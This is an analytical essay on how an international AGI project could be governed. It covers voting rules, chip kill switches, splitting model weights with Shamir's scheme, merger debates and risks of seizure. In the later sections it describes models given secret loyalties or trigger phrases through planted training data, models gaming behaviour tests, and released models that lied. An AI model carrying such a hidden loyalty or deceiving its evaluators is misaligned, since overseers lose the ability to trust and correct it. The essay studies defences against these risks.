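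This was probably an oversight, and a single sentence would correct it. Intelsat had a similar safeguard in the companion contract under which its members ran the system. Changes to that contract needed approval from two-thirds of the signatories, each with one vote. Intelsat's rule for important votes would also help, because it set the threshold at a fixed margin above the largest member's share. If the United States had 67.5% of the votes, a 12.5-point margin would raise the threshold to 80%, so the United States would still need allies.

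### Secrets shared among members

As with MAGIC, each additional member would increase the risk of leaks, and half of the project's computers would be outside the United States.

Intelsat is an imperfect guide here because it was built to share technology. Its members could freely use the inventions that came out of its contracts, except those relating to rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. An AGI project couldn't separate civilian from military technology so easily, since the same model might design a medicine for one user and a weapon for another. Hadshar expects military uses to be much more important for AGI than they were for communications satellites, and notes that American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

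Hadshar suggests restricting full technical access to a few founders and giving later members less. Five of MacAskill's nine founders already exchange secrets through the Five Eyes alliance, but the other four are outside it. Members could also use a model without receiving its weights, much as Intelsat's customers used a satellite without owning a rocket. A country with a share in the project also has less reason to steal from it or start a rival.

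These measures should make theft of the weights less likely, but they do less to protect methods, which researchers carry in their heads. The objection is therefore strong against a project with many members but weaker against one with nine, particularly if the realistic alternative is several private companies whose employees move between them. An American project with the same security and no foreign sites would probably leak less, so the plan's supporters have to argue that limiting American power is worth some extra risk of theft.

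### China's place in the plan

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it. China could join later as an investor. To make China more likely to join, he also leaves out Taiwan, even though he wants the countries essential to the chip industry as founders. Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get equity at a reduced price in return for chip factories.

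The offer to China is not very attractive. Even if China bought the whole 23% and every country with reserved shares voted with it, they would have 33% of the votes, and the nine founders could still pass any major decision with 67%. China would have to give up independent frontier training in exchange for profits, chips and a minority vote that could not block anything unless a founder did not vote with the others.

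Hadshar's case for a small group is that it can agree faster, run the project more easily and share technology that the law would keep from a larger group. She also accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. She suggests starting with a few founders and admitting others later with limited access. Intelsat grew this way, and its later members benefited when the American share fell. China might accept a weak position at first if the treaty guaranteed that its share of the votes could rise.

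The Soviet Union's absence did Intelsat little harm, but this is weak evidence that an AGI project could manage without China. Soviet engineers were behind in communications satellites, and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so the Soviet Union had little use for a global network. China has capable AI developers and strong reasons to want AGI. Without China, Intelsat for AGI could still restrain the United States and end the race among companies in the founding countries. It would not end the race between the two strongest AI powers unless China agreed to stop frontier training without joining, or lacked the chips to continue.

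### The coalition company and the five questions

Forethought's plan divides authority unusually clearly on paper, with the United States deciding ordinary matters and a wider group deciding major ones. But the draft treaty omits the requirement for founders' consent, and the wider group's control over major decisions won't be reliable until that is added. The technical path is fairly open because the organisation may hire several companies and change its compute threshold, though one government could control many of those choices. Outsiders face a limit of 10^27 FLOP and lose AI trade if they exceed it. The main internal checks are votes on major decisions, kill switches and split model weights, but the United States might refuse the last two or engineers might fail to build them. The treaty sets a deadline for renegotiation but no procedure for withdrawal, whereas a member of Intelsat could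 leave on three months' notice after settling its debts.

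## The case for several developers instead of one plan

Rose Hadshar, who studied Intelsat as a model for an AGI project, has also examined whether AGI projects should be merged. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), she and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose having the US government combine the country's AGI developers or shut down all but the leader, because either step would put too much power in one place.

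Even if nobody abused that power, whoever runs a single project might fund the wrong research, and there would be no competitor whose success could reveal the mistake.

### What a merger would change

A project with no Western rival would have less reason to hurry, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain might be small, because teams inside one project can still race each other and the government could slow down several companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They may look for flaws in a rival's system, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

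A merger could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. It would combine the West's computers, which should lengthen the lead and leave more time for a pause later. Merging three equal companies would triple the computing power available for one training run. If developers would otherwise make their largest runs four times bigger every year, that is a gain of about nine and a half months. China could cancel that gain by merging its own developers, stealing the weights or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could also slow the merged project. If American leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to defend a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

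Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. Without competitors, it could keep its best AI for itself, leaving everyone else with weaker tools. It would also have closer ties to the government, since a president can follow one project more easily than six. The designers could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or buying media companies. But these rules would work only as long as the government kept them, whereas companies with competitors have to sell good products to survive.

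The effect on theft is uncertain too. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also have more people able to leak its secrets. In an example Hadshar gives, three laboratories with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, because the government adds money and staff to beat China.

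Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger is probably harmful, mainly because they have seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. They list several things that could change their minds, including evidence that the government can't secure more than one project or that regulation can't restrain Western companies. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, but accept that a much higher risk might outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

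They also reject the argument that rising training costs make a merger inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and each cover its training costs. A government could keep the leader from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell cheap access to its models, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

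### From a Western project to an international one

The case for merging is stronger when the developers are in different countries, because no single government can regulate them all. Davidson and Hadshar accept this, but point out that an international merger would also concentrate more power, since it would combine developers that would otherwise have been more independent of each other than developers in one country.

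If China stayed out, as it initially would under Forethought's plan for nine founders, their analysis of the race with China would apply with little change. If China joined, the merger could end the one race that no existing government can regulate. Hadshar therefore finds a joint American and Chinese project easier to defend than a purely American one, though she thinks the two countries are very unlikely to agree to it. A joint project would lose most of the security benefit, because the country most likely to steal the weights would already be a member. One reader of the post added that the United States and its rivals might each run a secret project using methods learned in the shared one.

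The argument about closeness to one government is weaker for an international project, because each member has a reason to watch the others. The other arguments about power are stronger against a single exclusive project worldwide, because no independent developer would remain to expose misconduct or offer a competing product. They hardly apply to a pooled project like the European CERN for AI, which would add a developer.

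### More attempts, more failures and more successes

Readers' most serious objection is that building AGI is like drawing balls from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. Each project is another draw, so if a single misaligned AI could do irreparable harm, the world should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one before drawing again. This would be true even if the developers weren't racing.

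Davidson replied that one careful developer's success might also protect everyone. That developer could find and share a way to make AI safe, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or show that a cautious company can still make money.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose each project has an independent 20% chance of producing a dangerous AI. With one project, the risk of disaster is 20%. With three, it depends on what one result can do:

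| Assumption | Risk with one project | Risk with three projects |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous AI is enough to cause disaster | 20% | 49% |
| One safe AI is enough to prevent disaster | 20% | 0.8% |

Both figures for three projects are too extreme. AI companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. But the table does show that the answer depends on whether attack or defence is easier, not just on the number of projects. The reader thought that attack was easier and that companies were unlikely to give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson thinks one success matters more now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could destroy the world.

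In a later exchange, the reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers had kept using them. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers to demand safe AI, and said he had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. A government that accepted this would aim for a small number of closely regulated developers rather than open competition.

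Another objection is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. A reader imagined a thief with a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. If the thief split the same effort among three, the chance of success might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one success would rise to 70%. Hadshar answered that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and she expects the US government could strongly protect two to five. If the thief's chance against each project were only 5%, three projects would still be riskier than one, but the combined chance would be 14%. Better security for all three would therefore help more than closing two, which would leave the thief with a 50% chance against the one that remained.

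Davidson and Hadshar also sketch a compromise. One project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of producing a model. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A comment under the post suggests requiring more than five such companies and banning the project from doing anything else. The compromise would end the race to train bigger models while keeping competition among sellers, but a single organisation would still decide how to train the models everyone else depends on.

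### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to keep AGI in private companies and let the whole world buy shares in them. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence. His model has five elements:

1. The companies encourage investors in many countries to buy shares.
2. Governments make it harder for themselves to seize the companies or their profits.
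3. The companies adopt stricter internal controls than a normal large corporation.
4. A government sets rules for responsible AI development, or becomes a partner in the business.
5. Countries add treaties and other measures as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom expects a country that owns part of a foreign AGI company to have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Rich and powerful shareholders, in the host country and abroad, would also have a personal interest in opposing a seizure of the company. He prefers property law to a treaty organisation for AGI because courts and investors already understand property law, while a treaty organisation would be new and slow to set up.

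The model has two versions. In the first, several companies compete, much as they do today. In the second, the host government favours one company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp. The government could subsidise it, let it buy its rivals, restrict their access to chips, or refuse everyone else a licence. Foreign countries could own shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20% each. Some of the data centres would be abroad, and foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys that the American data centres need to keep running. Shutting the data centres down would take two-thirds of the keyholders, so no country could do it alone. Bostrom does not say which version he prefers.

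Owning shares would not necessarily give people much influence. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders and other key parties held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, they would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but a company could follow his outline and still leave its founders in control.

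He compares his model with three public alternatives:

- A national programme on the pattern of the Manhattan Project would exclude almost 96% of the world's population, and only the government could stop it. Under open investment, the company and the government could each refuse to proceed. Bostrom notes that only a handful of leaders in Congress knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it as vice president.
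- A CERN for AGI would be fairer to other countries, but it would need a great deal of public money. It would also struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world, and might be too slow to compete.
- An Intelsat for AGI comes closest, because it would also have investors and expect profits. Private shareholders would reduce the need for public money and might help to deter a seizure. On the other hand, some countries would consider an official project more legitimate and would prefer not to have the United States tax their share of the profits.

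Bostrom also points out that none of these projects would stop others from building AGI unless governments added a ban, and the same is true of his own model.

His argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. An American project in which every citizen had an equal stake would score 0.96. This is a point against nationalisation, but it has little bearing on an international project. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9% of the world's population, so equal stakes for their citizens would score about 0.91, about the same as worldwide share ownership. In practice, neither the citizens' stakes nor the shareholders' votes would be equal.

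Open investment in several companies doesn't end the race between them. Bostrom acknowledges that if one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it. Investors can reduce their own risk by buying shares in every competitor, but that doesn't make any of them slow down. A single company could slow down, but only because the government had suppressed the others, which brings back most of the dangers that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

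The model would also let founders and early investors keep enormous fortunes from a technology that many of them consider dangerous. Anyone who thinks these people made the world less safe by starting the race will object to rewarding them. Governments could tax the largest gains heavily, but a tax close to 100% would amount to the seizure that Bostrom wants to rule out. His best defence is that the realistic alternative might be a private company with even fewer owners.

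Shareholders and the host government hold authority in this model. The companies may use any technical method, and outsiders may compete unless the government has chosen a single company. The main internal checks are each company's board and, if governments agree to install them, the foreign keys. Investors can leave by selling their shares, which is easier than withdrawing from any of the treaties. Bostrom intends the arrangement for the period before full superintelligence, but doesn't say how it would end.

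### The problem of choosing one direction

The planning objection concerns errors that honest and capable managers would make. If the board of a single project rejects a research direction, that direction gets little money or computing power, so evidence that it was the right one may never appear. MAGIC's bet on safer model designs carries this risk. Scott's "single planning authority" makes this kind of mistake even when it means well.

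ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how one large international plan can go wrong. Its members are Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. According to TechSpot, the original plan was for the reactor to start operating in 2020 and cost about $5 billion. By 2024 the cost had passed $22 billion, and managers had proposed spending another $5 billion. These totals are rough because members mostly contribute components instead of cash.

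ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the old schedule with the new one:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, the start of research |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power station | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay in first operation overstates how far the project slipped, because the two plans define first operation differently. The other two milestones slipped by three and four years. It is more worrying that ITER's managers said in October 2020 that the 2025 date was out of reach, but did not propose a new plan until June 2024. The pandemic and the difficulty of building unprecedented components caused some of the delay. ITER also admits that some of its planning was too optimistic, and *IBF2025 ITER BASELINE* (2025), a set of slides on the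 new schedule, lists "unrealistic plans" as a cause.

A fault in the ITER fusion reactor shows how vulnerable a single machine can be. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, tests in 2021 found a leak in the reactor's thermal shield. Engineers traced it to cracks, decided to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe, and removed a section of the reactor they had already installed. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that by October 2026 they had installed six of the nine sections, and the last large piece of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fuel, had reached the site.

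Delays and high costs don't prove that several smaller projects would have done better. Any first machine of this size would probably have run late, and an AI developer can retrain a faulty model much faster than engineers can rebuild a reactor. ITER's choice of design is a closer parallel. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines its fuel with magnets. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that supporters of one big tokamak won most of the public money for fusion and left little for better designs. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and computers, whoever was in charge. Their disagreement is hard to settle because the neglected designs never got enough money to be tested.

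ITER, the international fusion project, never had a monopoly on fusion research. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laboratory that uses lasers instead of ITER's magnets, produced more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. ITER has also benefited from outside work. In 2024 its managers replaced beryllium with tungsten as the reactor's inner wall material, after smaller machines in Germany, France and China had tested tungsten. An exclusive AGI project would have no outside developers of comparable size to learn from.

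The effect of a delay like ITER's would also depend on the project's design. A slow pooled project would fall behind private companies and become irrelevant, while a slow exclusive project would hold back the most advanced AI everywhere, as long as the ban worked. One reader considered this slowdown the main benefit of a merger, and complained that Davidson and Hadshar had treated it as a drawback. Davidson replied that he doesn't want bureaucracy to slow everything down, because that would delay safety research too; a deliberate pause would be better.

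### Rival teams inside one project

Supporters of a single project can answer that it could have several teams. At CERN, for example, two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, studied proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. They built detectors with different magnets and analysed their data separately. In July 2012 both announced a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson. Their published measurements of its mass differed by less than 1%, and each team calculated that random noise had less than about one chance in three million of producing its signal. A mistake in one detector or analysis is unlikely to have produced the same result in the other.

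Agreement between two teams is still not proof. In 2015 both teams saw a weaker hint of a particle six times as heavy as the Higgs. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on it before more data in 2016 showed that the hint was probably noise.

ATLAS and CMS also depend on the same accelerator. In September 2008 an electrical fault damaged its magnets, and neither team had any collisions to study for more than a year. With two detectors, the teams could check each other's results, but collider research could continue during the shutdown only because the Tevatron, the rival American collider, was still running.

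The Manhattan Project is better evidence that one authority can avoid relying on one method. In 1942 its leaders had five possible ways to produce material for a bomb and could not tell which would work, so they decided to pursue all five, though they soon dropped the centrifuge. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1 billion on three other ways of enriching uranium and $390 million on producing plutonium, together about three-quarters of its budget. The enrichment plants ended up working in sequence, each enriching the uranium further. The project also worked on more than one bomb design. In 1944 its physicists discovered that the gun-type bomb they had planned for plutonium would not work, but a small team had been working on the alternative, implosion, since 1943.

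The Manhattan Project is a strong counterexample to the claim that a central planner must choose a single path. But it had an enormous budget, a deadline everybody accepted, and results that were easy to measure, such as whether a plant produced enriched uranium. The board of an AGI project would have to compare safety methods whose failures might stay hidden until the AI became much more capable.

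One of the Manhattan Project's methods also came from outside it. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the US Navy, had developed a way to enrich uranium with heat, but the project's managers had passed it over. When their own plants fell behind schedule in 1944, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded them to try it, and contractors built a plant within months. The plant probably brought the uranium bomb forward only slightly. Still, the method was available because Abelson worked for the Navy, which had its own budget.

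### Bengio's network and the money behind it

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, proposed a design with several laboratories from the start in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. His summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, describes non-profit laboratories, independent of governments, that would work together to defend democracy and human rights and to protect people from AI that escapes human control. He wants to avoid both a "single point of failure" and too much economic, political or military power in one place. The laboratories would be subject to strong rules with an international and democratic mandate.

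A network like this would handle many technical mistakes better than one laboratory. Researchers could repeat one another's experiments, attack one another's models and try different methods. If a government seized one laboratory, or its managers made a disastrous choice, the others could carry on. MAGIC's fallback of several coordinated laboratories would have some of the same advantages. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers understands Bengio's idea as a coalition that builds several AGIs at the same pace, each on its own computers, so that no laboratory gets far ahead.

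How much protection this offers depends on who funds the laboratories. Suppose a new safety method is sound, but any given funder has a 30% chance of rejecting it. If five funders decide independently, the chance that all of them reject it is about 0.2%. If one board funds five laboratories and decides which methods they may pursue, the chance is 30%, the same as with one laboratory. Letting the laboratories choose their own methods helps only until the board decides whether to renew their budgets, and MAGIC's fallback has the same weakness.

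Rival teams can find mistakes in one another's experiments, but they cannot easily show that the board has set the wrong safety standard or asked the wrong question. If the board is wrong about what counts as safe, all five laboratories may work to meet the same bad standard.

ATLAS and CMS avoided much of this problem because universities and national agencies paid for most of their work. CERN covered less than a quarter of the cost of either detector. An AGI network could copy that arrangement by having different countries fund different laboratories, with budgets fixed for several years. It could also let a small group of members pay for research that the majority has rejected, and give each laboratory the right to publish criticism of the board.

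Having several private developers doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. The leading companies all build large language models, and their methods and staff overlap so much that five companies might be pursuing only two or three distinct approaches. A well-funded network that backed unfashionable ideas could explore more directions than the market does.

Governments can also limit AI centrally without planning the research centrally. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central body could approve any significantly more capable training run while several developers choose their own methods. One reader objected that such strict control is still centralisation, but Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training. If a regulator wrongly refuses a training run, the run is delayed but developers can keep working on the idea at a smaller scale, whereas a board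 that controls all the money and computers can end the work altogether.

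## Who could seize control of the project, and what would stop them

A board that funds the wrong research can change course only while it still controls the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If that happened, whoever had seized control of the project could also control that government.

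### How a project could become a government

The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers solve alignment, so AI systems do what their developers intend.
2. The project writes the model specification, and its board has the last word when the text is unclear or needs changing. The board therefore controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
3. An intelligence explosion quickly takes the project from AGI to superintelligence.
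4. Superintelligence gives the project such a large advantage that it could dominate the world unless others stopped it quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine it automating over 99% of the economy, building an army very fast or disarming other countries without bloodshed.

After that, other countries would have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

The last two steps need an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and stays inside the project. Suppose the project is six months ahead of its closest rival. If AI becomes four times more efficient each year, the project's AI is twice as efficient as the rival's, and the rival can make up for that with twice as many chips. Forethought's plan for an international project mentions a possible 100,000-fold gain in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the project's AI about 300 times as efficient as the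 rival's. But if the explosion ended after one month, efficiency would have grown less than threefold. A rival could also catch up at once by stealing the weights.

MacAskill and Hadshar admit that nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated an explosion would be, and MacAskill has since become more doubtful about a large one. An army also needs factories, metals and electricity, which take time to obtain, and the project would have to buy many of them from outsiders. Countries with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that AI might undermine this deterrent, for instance through much better missile defence, but a missile shield is hard to build in secret. If researchers can't align AI, a human faction couldn't use it to rule either, though misaligned AI would be a worse problem for everyone.

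The argument is a reason to prepare for a dangerous possibility, not a forecast that it will happen. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. An international project lacks that check because it has no government above it, so its founders have to build the restraints themselves.

### If the host country takes the data centres

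Forethought worries that after the project created AGI, the American government might seize the half of the project's computers located in the United States. The kill switches and split weights that Forethought proposes would guard against this, but the draft treaty includes neither.

If the other founders' kill switch worked by sending a stop signal, the host could defeat it by cutting a cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires:

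1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which handles all the data going in and out.
2. Governments sign a cryptographic licence that lets the chip run until a set date. The rules can require signatures from all of them or from a majority.
3. If no new licence arrives in time, the second processor stops the chip.
4. If someone tries to open the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the chip's secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again.

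A host that cut the cable would now stop receiving new licences. But it could keep using the computers until the current licence expired, which might be long enough during an intelligence explosion. The table shows how much more efficient the seized AI could become in that time.

| Time left on the licence | Efficiency grows 4-fold a year | Efficiency grows 100,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.4 times | 18 times |
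| One month | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| One week | 1.03 times | 1.25 times |

Petrie and colleagues give the example of requiring chips to install a software update every three months. A three-month licence would be far too long in the fast case. A one-week licence would be much safer, but a network failure or a diplomatic quarrel could then stop the project's work within days.

Forethought doesn't specify whether one country could use the kill switch alone. If every licence needed all nine founders' signatures, a rival could stop the project by bribing or threatening the weakest of them. If six signatures were enough, any four founders could stop the project by refusing to sign. Six seems better, because neither the United States nor a small country could then block the project alone.

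The host might still get around the chips' protections. It could practise opening the cases on spare chips for years before it seized anything. If the host were the United States, its intelligence agencies might also persuade a chip designer to leave a hidden flaw, since American companies design most advanced AI chips. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and having every party monitor the supply chain. They are confident that some version of these chips is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure.

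The host could also run the model on ordinary chips instead of the sealed ones, since American companies own huge numbers of them. A kill switch is therefore not much use unless the model's weights also can't be copied off the sealed chips.

### Splitting the weights among nine founders

Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought doesn't name a method for this, but Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, published in 1979, would be suitable.

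The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, *k*, and then choose five other numbers at random to define a curve:

*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve, including *k*, which is its height at *x* = 0. With five points, there is a curve that fits each possible value of *k*, so five founders together learn nothing about the key. (Cryptographers use arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, but the principle is the same.) The United States would need five partners to decrypt the model, and the model could still be decrypted if three founders' points were lost.

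This protects a stored copy very well. A host country that seized the disks would get only scrambled data, which it could not unscramble by force. But chips need the unscrambled weights to run the model, so once six founders have agreed and the staff have loaded the model, the data centre holds a usable copy that a thief could take.

Engineers can split a model across several computers so that each holds only a part that reveals nothing by itself, but running a model this way is extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours, and the most capable models are much larger.

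Secure hardware, which keeps a program's data encrypted in memory, is fast enough to be practical. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which it slows the work by less than 7%. Cloud customers use it to protect themselves from other people's software, but they still trust the company that keeps the machines. A host government would have the specialised equipment and physical access that, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, allow someone to break the protection on a running machine.

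The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose would narrow this gap, because they could encrypt the weights before releasing them and let only approved chips decrypt them. The sealed chips would have to do this from the start of training. Otherwise the staff would have a complete copy of the weights before anyone divided them, and nobody could prove that the staff hadn't kept another copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this use of encryption model locking and recommends combining it with other controls, because a lock on release doesn't stop insiders from misusing a model after training.

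Joint control has had one small trial, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested a model on secure hardware, and each could approve or refuse the computations. The test took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which was already public, and neither side was trying to cheat. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can share control of a computation, but it provides little evidence about whether the arrangement would survive an attack by the country that owned the building housing the hardware.

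### Managers who act without the board

The project's own managers could seize control without physical force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a few people take power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is loyal only to them, someone could give the AI a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most dangerous capabilities for itself.

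A director who wants to misuse a laboratory today needs engineers, who can refuse or alert a journalist. As AI takes over their work, this protection disappears. *the main impact from automated ai production concentration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a more automated firm may be easier to seize for this reason. The danger would therefore grow as the project succeeded, even if its rules stayed the same.

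Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends security that works even against senior executives, sharing information about what models can do and how the project uses its computers, and giving several independent groups access to the same capabilities. The security recommendation is the easiest to put into a treaty. No manager should be able to run a model without its safeguards unless someone from another member country approves, and the records should go directly to the board.

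The board would also need people who could understand those records. Its governors would mostly be officials, and a monopoly would leave few experts outside the project, a loss that worries Davidson and Hadshar. Each founder could employ its own technical team, with the right to inspect any computer in the project.

Sharing capabilities seems to conflict with secrecy, because each additional copy of a model is another target for theft. Sealed chips could reduce this conflict by letting a member run the model privately on its own territory without being able to extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The project could not take the model back. If every founder had this access, the managers would lose their exclusive use of the model.

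### A bloc that controls the board

A group of members could dominate the project without breaking any rule. A separate vote of the founders would stop the United States from passing major decisions alone, but the five countries of the Five Eyes alliance would need only one of the other four founders to reach the six votes required.

Those six countries could release a model and decrypt its weights. If licences followed the same rule, they could also keep the chips running, so a single bloc could defeat all three checks. A simple improvement would be to require that the six include at least two of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

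MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that, if each person had a vote, a country could take over the board after AGI by increasing its population very quickly with digital citizens or artificial wombs. They would therefore fix each country's voting share. But under MacAskill's plan, a member that grew rich from AI could buy more equity, and with it more votes, unless the treaty capped its share as Intelsat's second agreement did.

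### A model trained to obey a faction

If the project's AI secretly obeyed one group, that group could control the project even if everyone else kept their votes. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by requiring limits on the model specification, which should, for example, stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The wording should be broader, because it doesn't clearly cover an alliance, a political party or the company that builds the model.

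A good specification also doesn't show what the model has learned. A programmer could add training data that teaches the model to obey whoever uses a certain phrase, and the model might follow the specification until someone used the phrase. Forethought recommends auditing the model, its training data and its training code, and having several independent groups try to make the model misbehave.

Sealed chips could help the auditors by recording the data and computation used to produce each model. Developers could then show that they had used only data from an approved list, though the auditors would still have to recognise any harmful data on that list. Petrie and colleagues also consider it an open problem to verify in practice that a model was trained to follow a particular specification. Tests of behaviour can mislead because a developer can train a model to do well on them. Letting teams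 from several members examine the whole process would be safer, since a conspirator would have to fool all of them.

The founders could also weaken the second step of the world-government argument by writing a specification that requires the AI to refuse orders that break the treaty, even if they come from the board. A captured board would then control much less. But honest members would also find it harder to correct a mistake in the specification, so the treaty would need a procedure for changing the specification, perhaps with a waiting period and the consent of six founders.

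### Whether democracies would restrain one another

MacAskill and Hadshar expect several democracies to resist autocracy better than one. They give a deliberately simple model in a footnote. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to seize the project, the chance that all of them have such ambitions is 20% to the power of *n*, or 0.16% for four leaders.

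The result depends on *n*. If the United States could pass major decisions alone, *n* would be one and the risk would be 20% again, however many allies had signed. The model also assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but political movements spread between democracies. And it covers only a single moment, while Forethought's interim treaty could last until as late as 2045. Four full American presidential terms fit between January 2029 and January 2045. If each carried an independent 20% risk of an authoritarian president, the chance of at least one would be 59%. A coalition can help a great deal, but only if its rules really require several governments to agree throughout that period.

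Forethought also cites a survey to argue that a worldwide democracy might be more authoritarian than a coalition of likely members. It reports that 64% of people in 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

These figures are based on Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covers about 31,000 adults. Its headline figure for all 24 countries is a median of 31%, and individual countries range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% doesn't appear in Pew's article and is probably Forethought's population-weighted average. If so, India alone accounts for about 35 of the 64 percentage points, because it has about two-fifths of the surveyed countries' combined population.

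A population average is relevant to a world government with one vote per person, while a median describes a typical country. The likely members look typical, since The Independent reports 32% for the United States and 37% for Britain, both slightly above the median.

The survey is also weak evidence about who would seize an AGI project. It counted respondents as supporters if they approved of either military rule or a leader free from parliament and the courts. When Pew asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, almost nobody proposed replacing it. Governments would make up the project's board, so the strength of each country's courts and elections would matter more than its citizens' survey answers.

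In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that a single dominant project would make the risk worse. He compares it to the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even those who want to do good. People and organisations behave well partly because others can reward or punish them. Someone with enough power no longer feels this pressure, and hears less criticism because subordinates hide bad news. That much power also attracts people who will act unethically to get it.

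Cotton-Barratt thinks the 20% in MacAskill and Hadshar's model is too low, because ambitious people would compete harder for any office that controlled the project. He thinks an international coalition would be better than one company or country, but still partly illegitimate without citizens' support, which would be hard to win during a fast intelligence explosion. He would prefer several projects that could punish one another's misconduct, though they might also collude.

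His essay is deliberately one-sided and offers no historical cases, so it can't show how large the effect is. Still, some of its advice is easy to apply, such as his warning against letting one person gain too much control over who else has power. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include appointing the organisation's leaders, so the United States could apparently choose them alone. Adding those appointments to the list would be a small change.

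### Power that members keep outside the project

Voting rules, audits and limits on the specification only work if someone can respond when the project ignores them. Splitting the model's weights among governments, by contrast, protects a stored copy mathematically, even if the project is stronger than they are. But a project that could coerce six governments could collect the six shares needed to reconstruct the weights.

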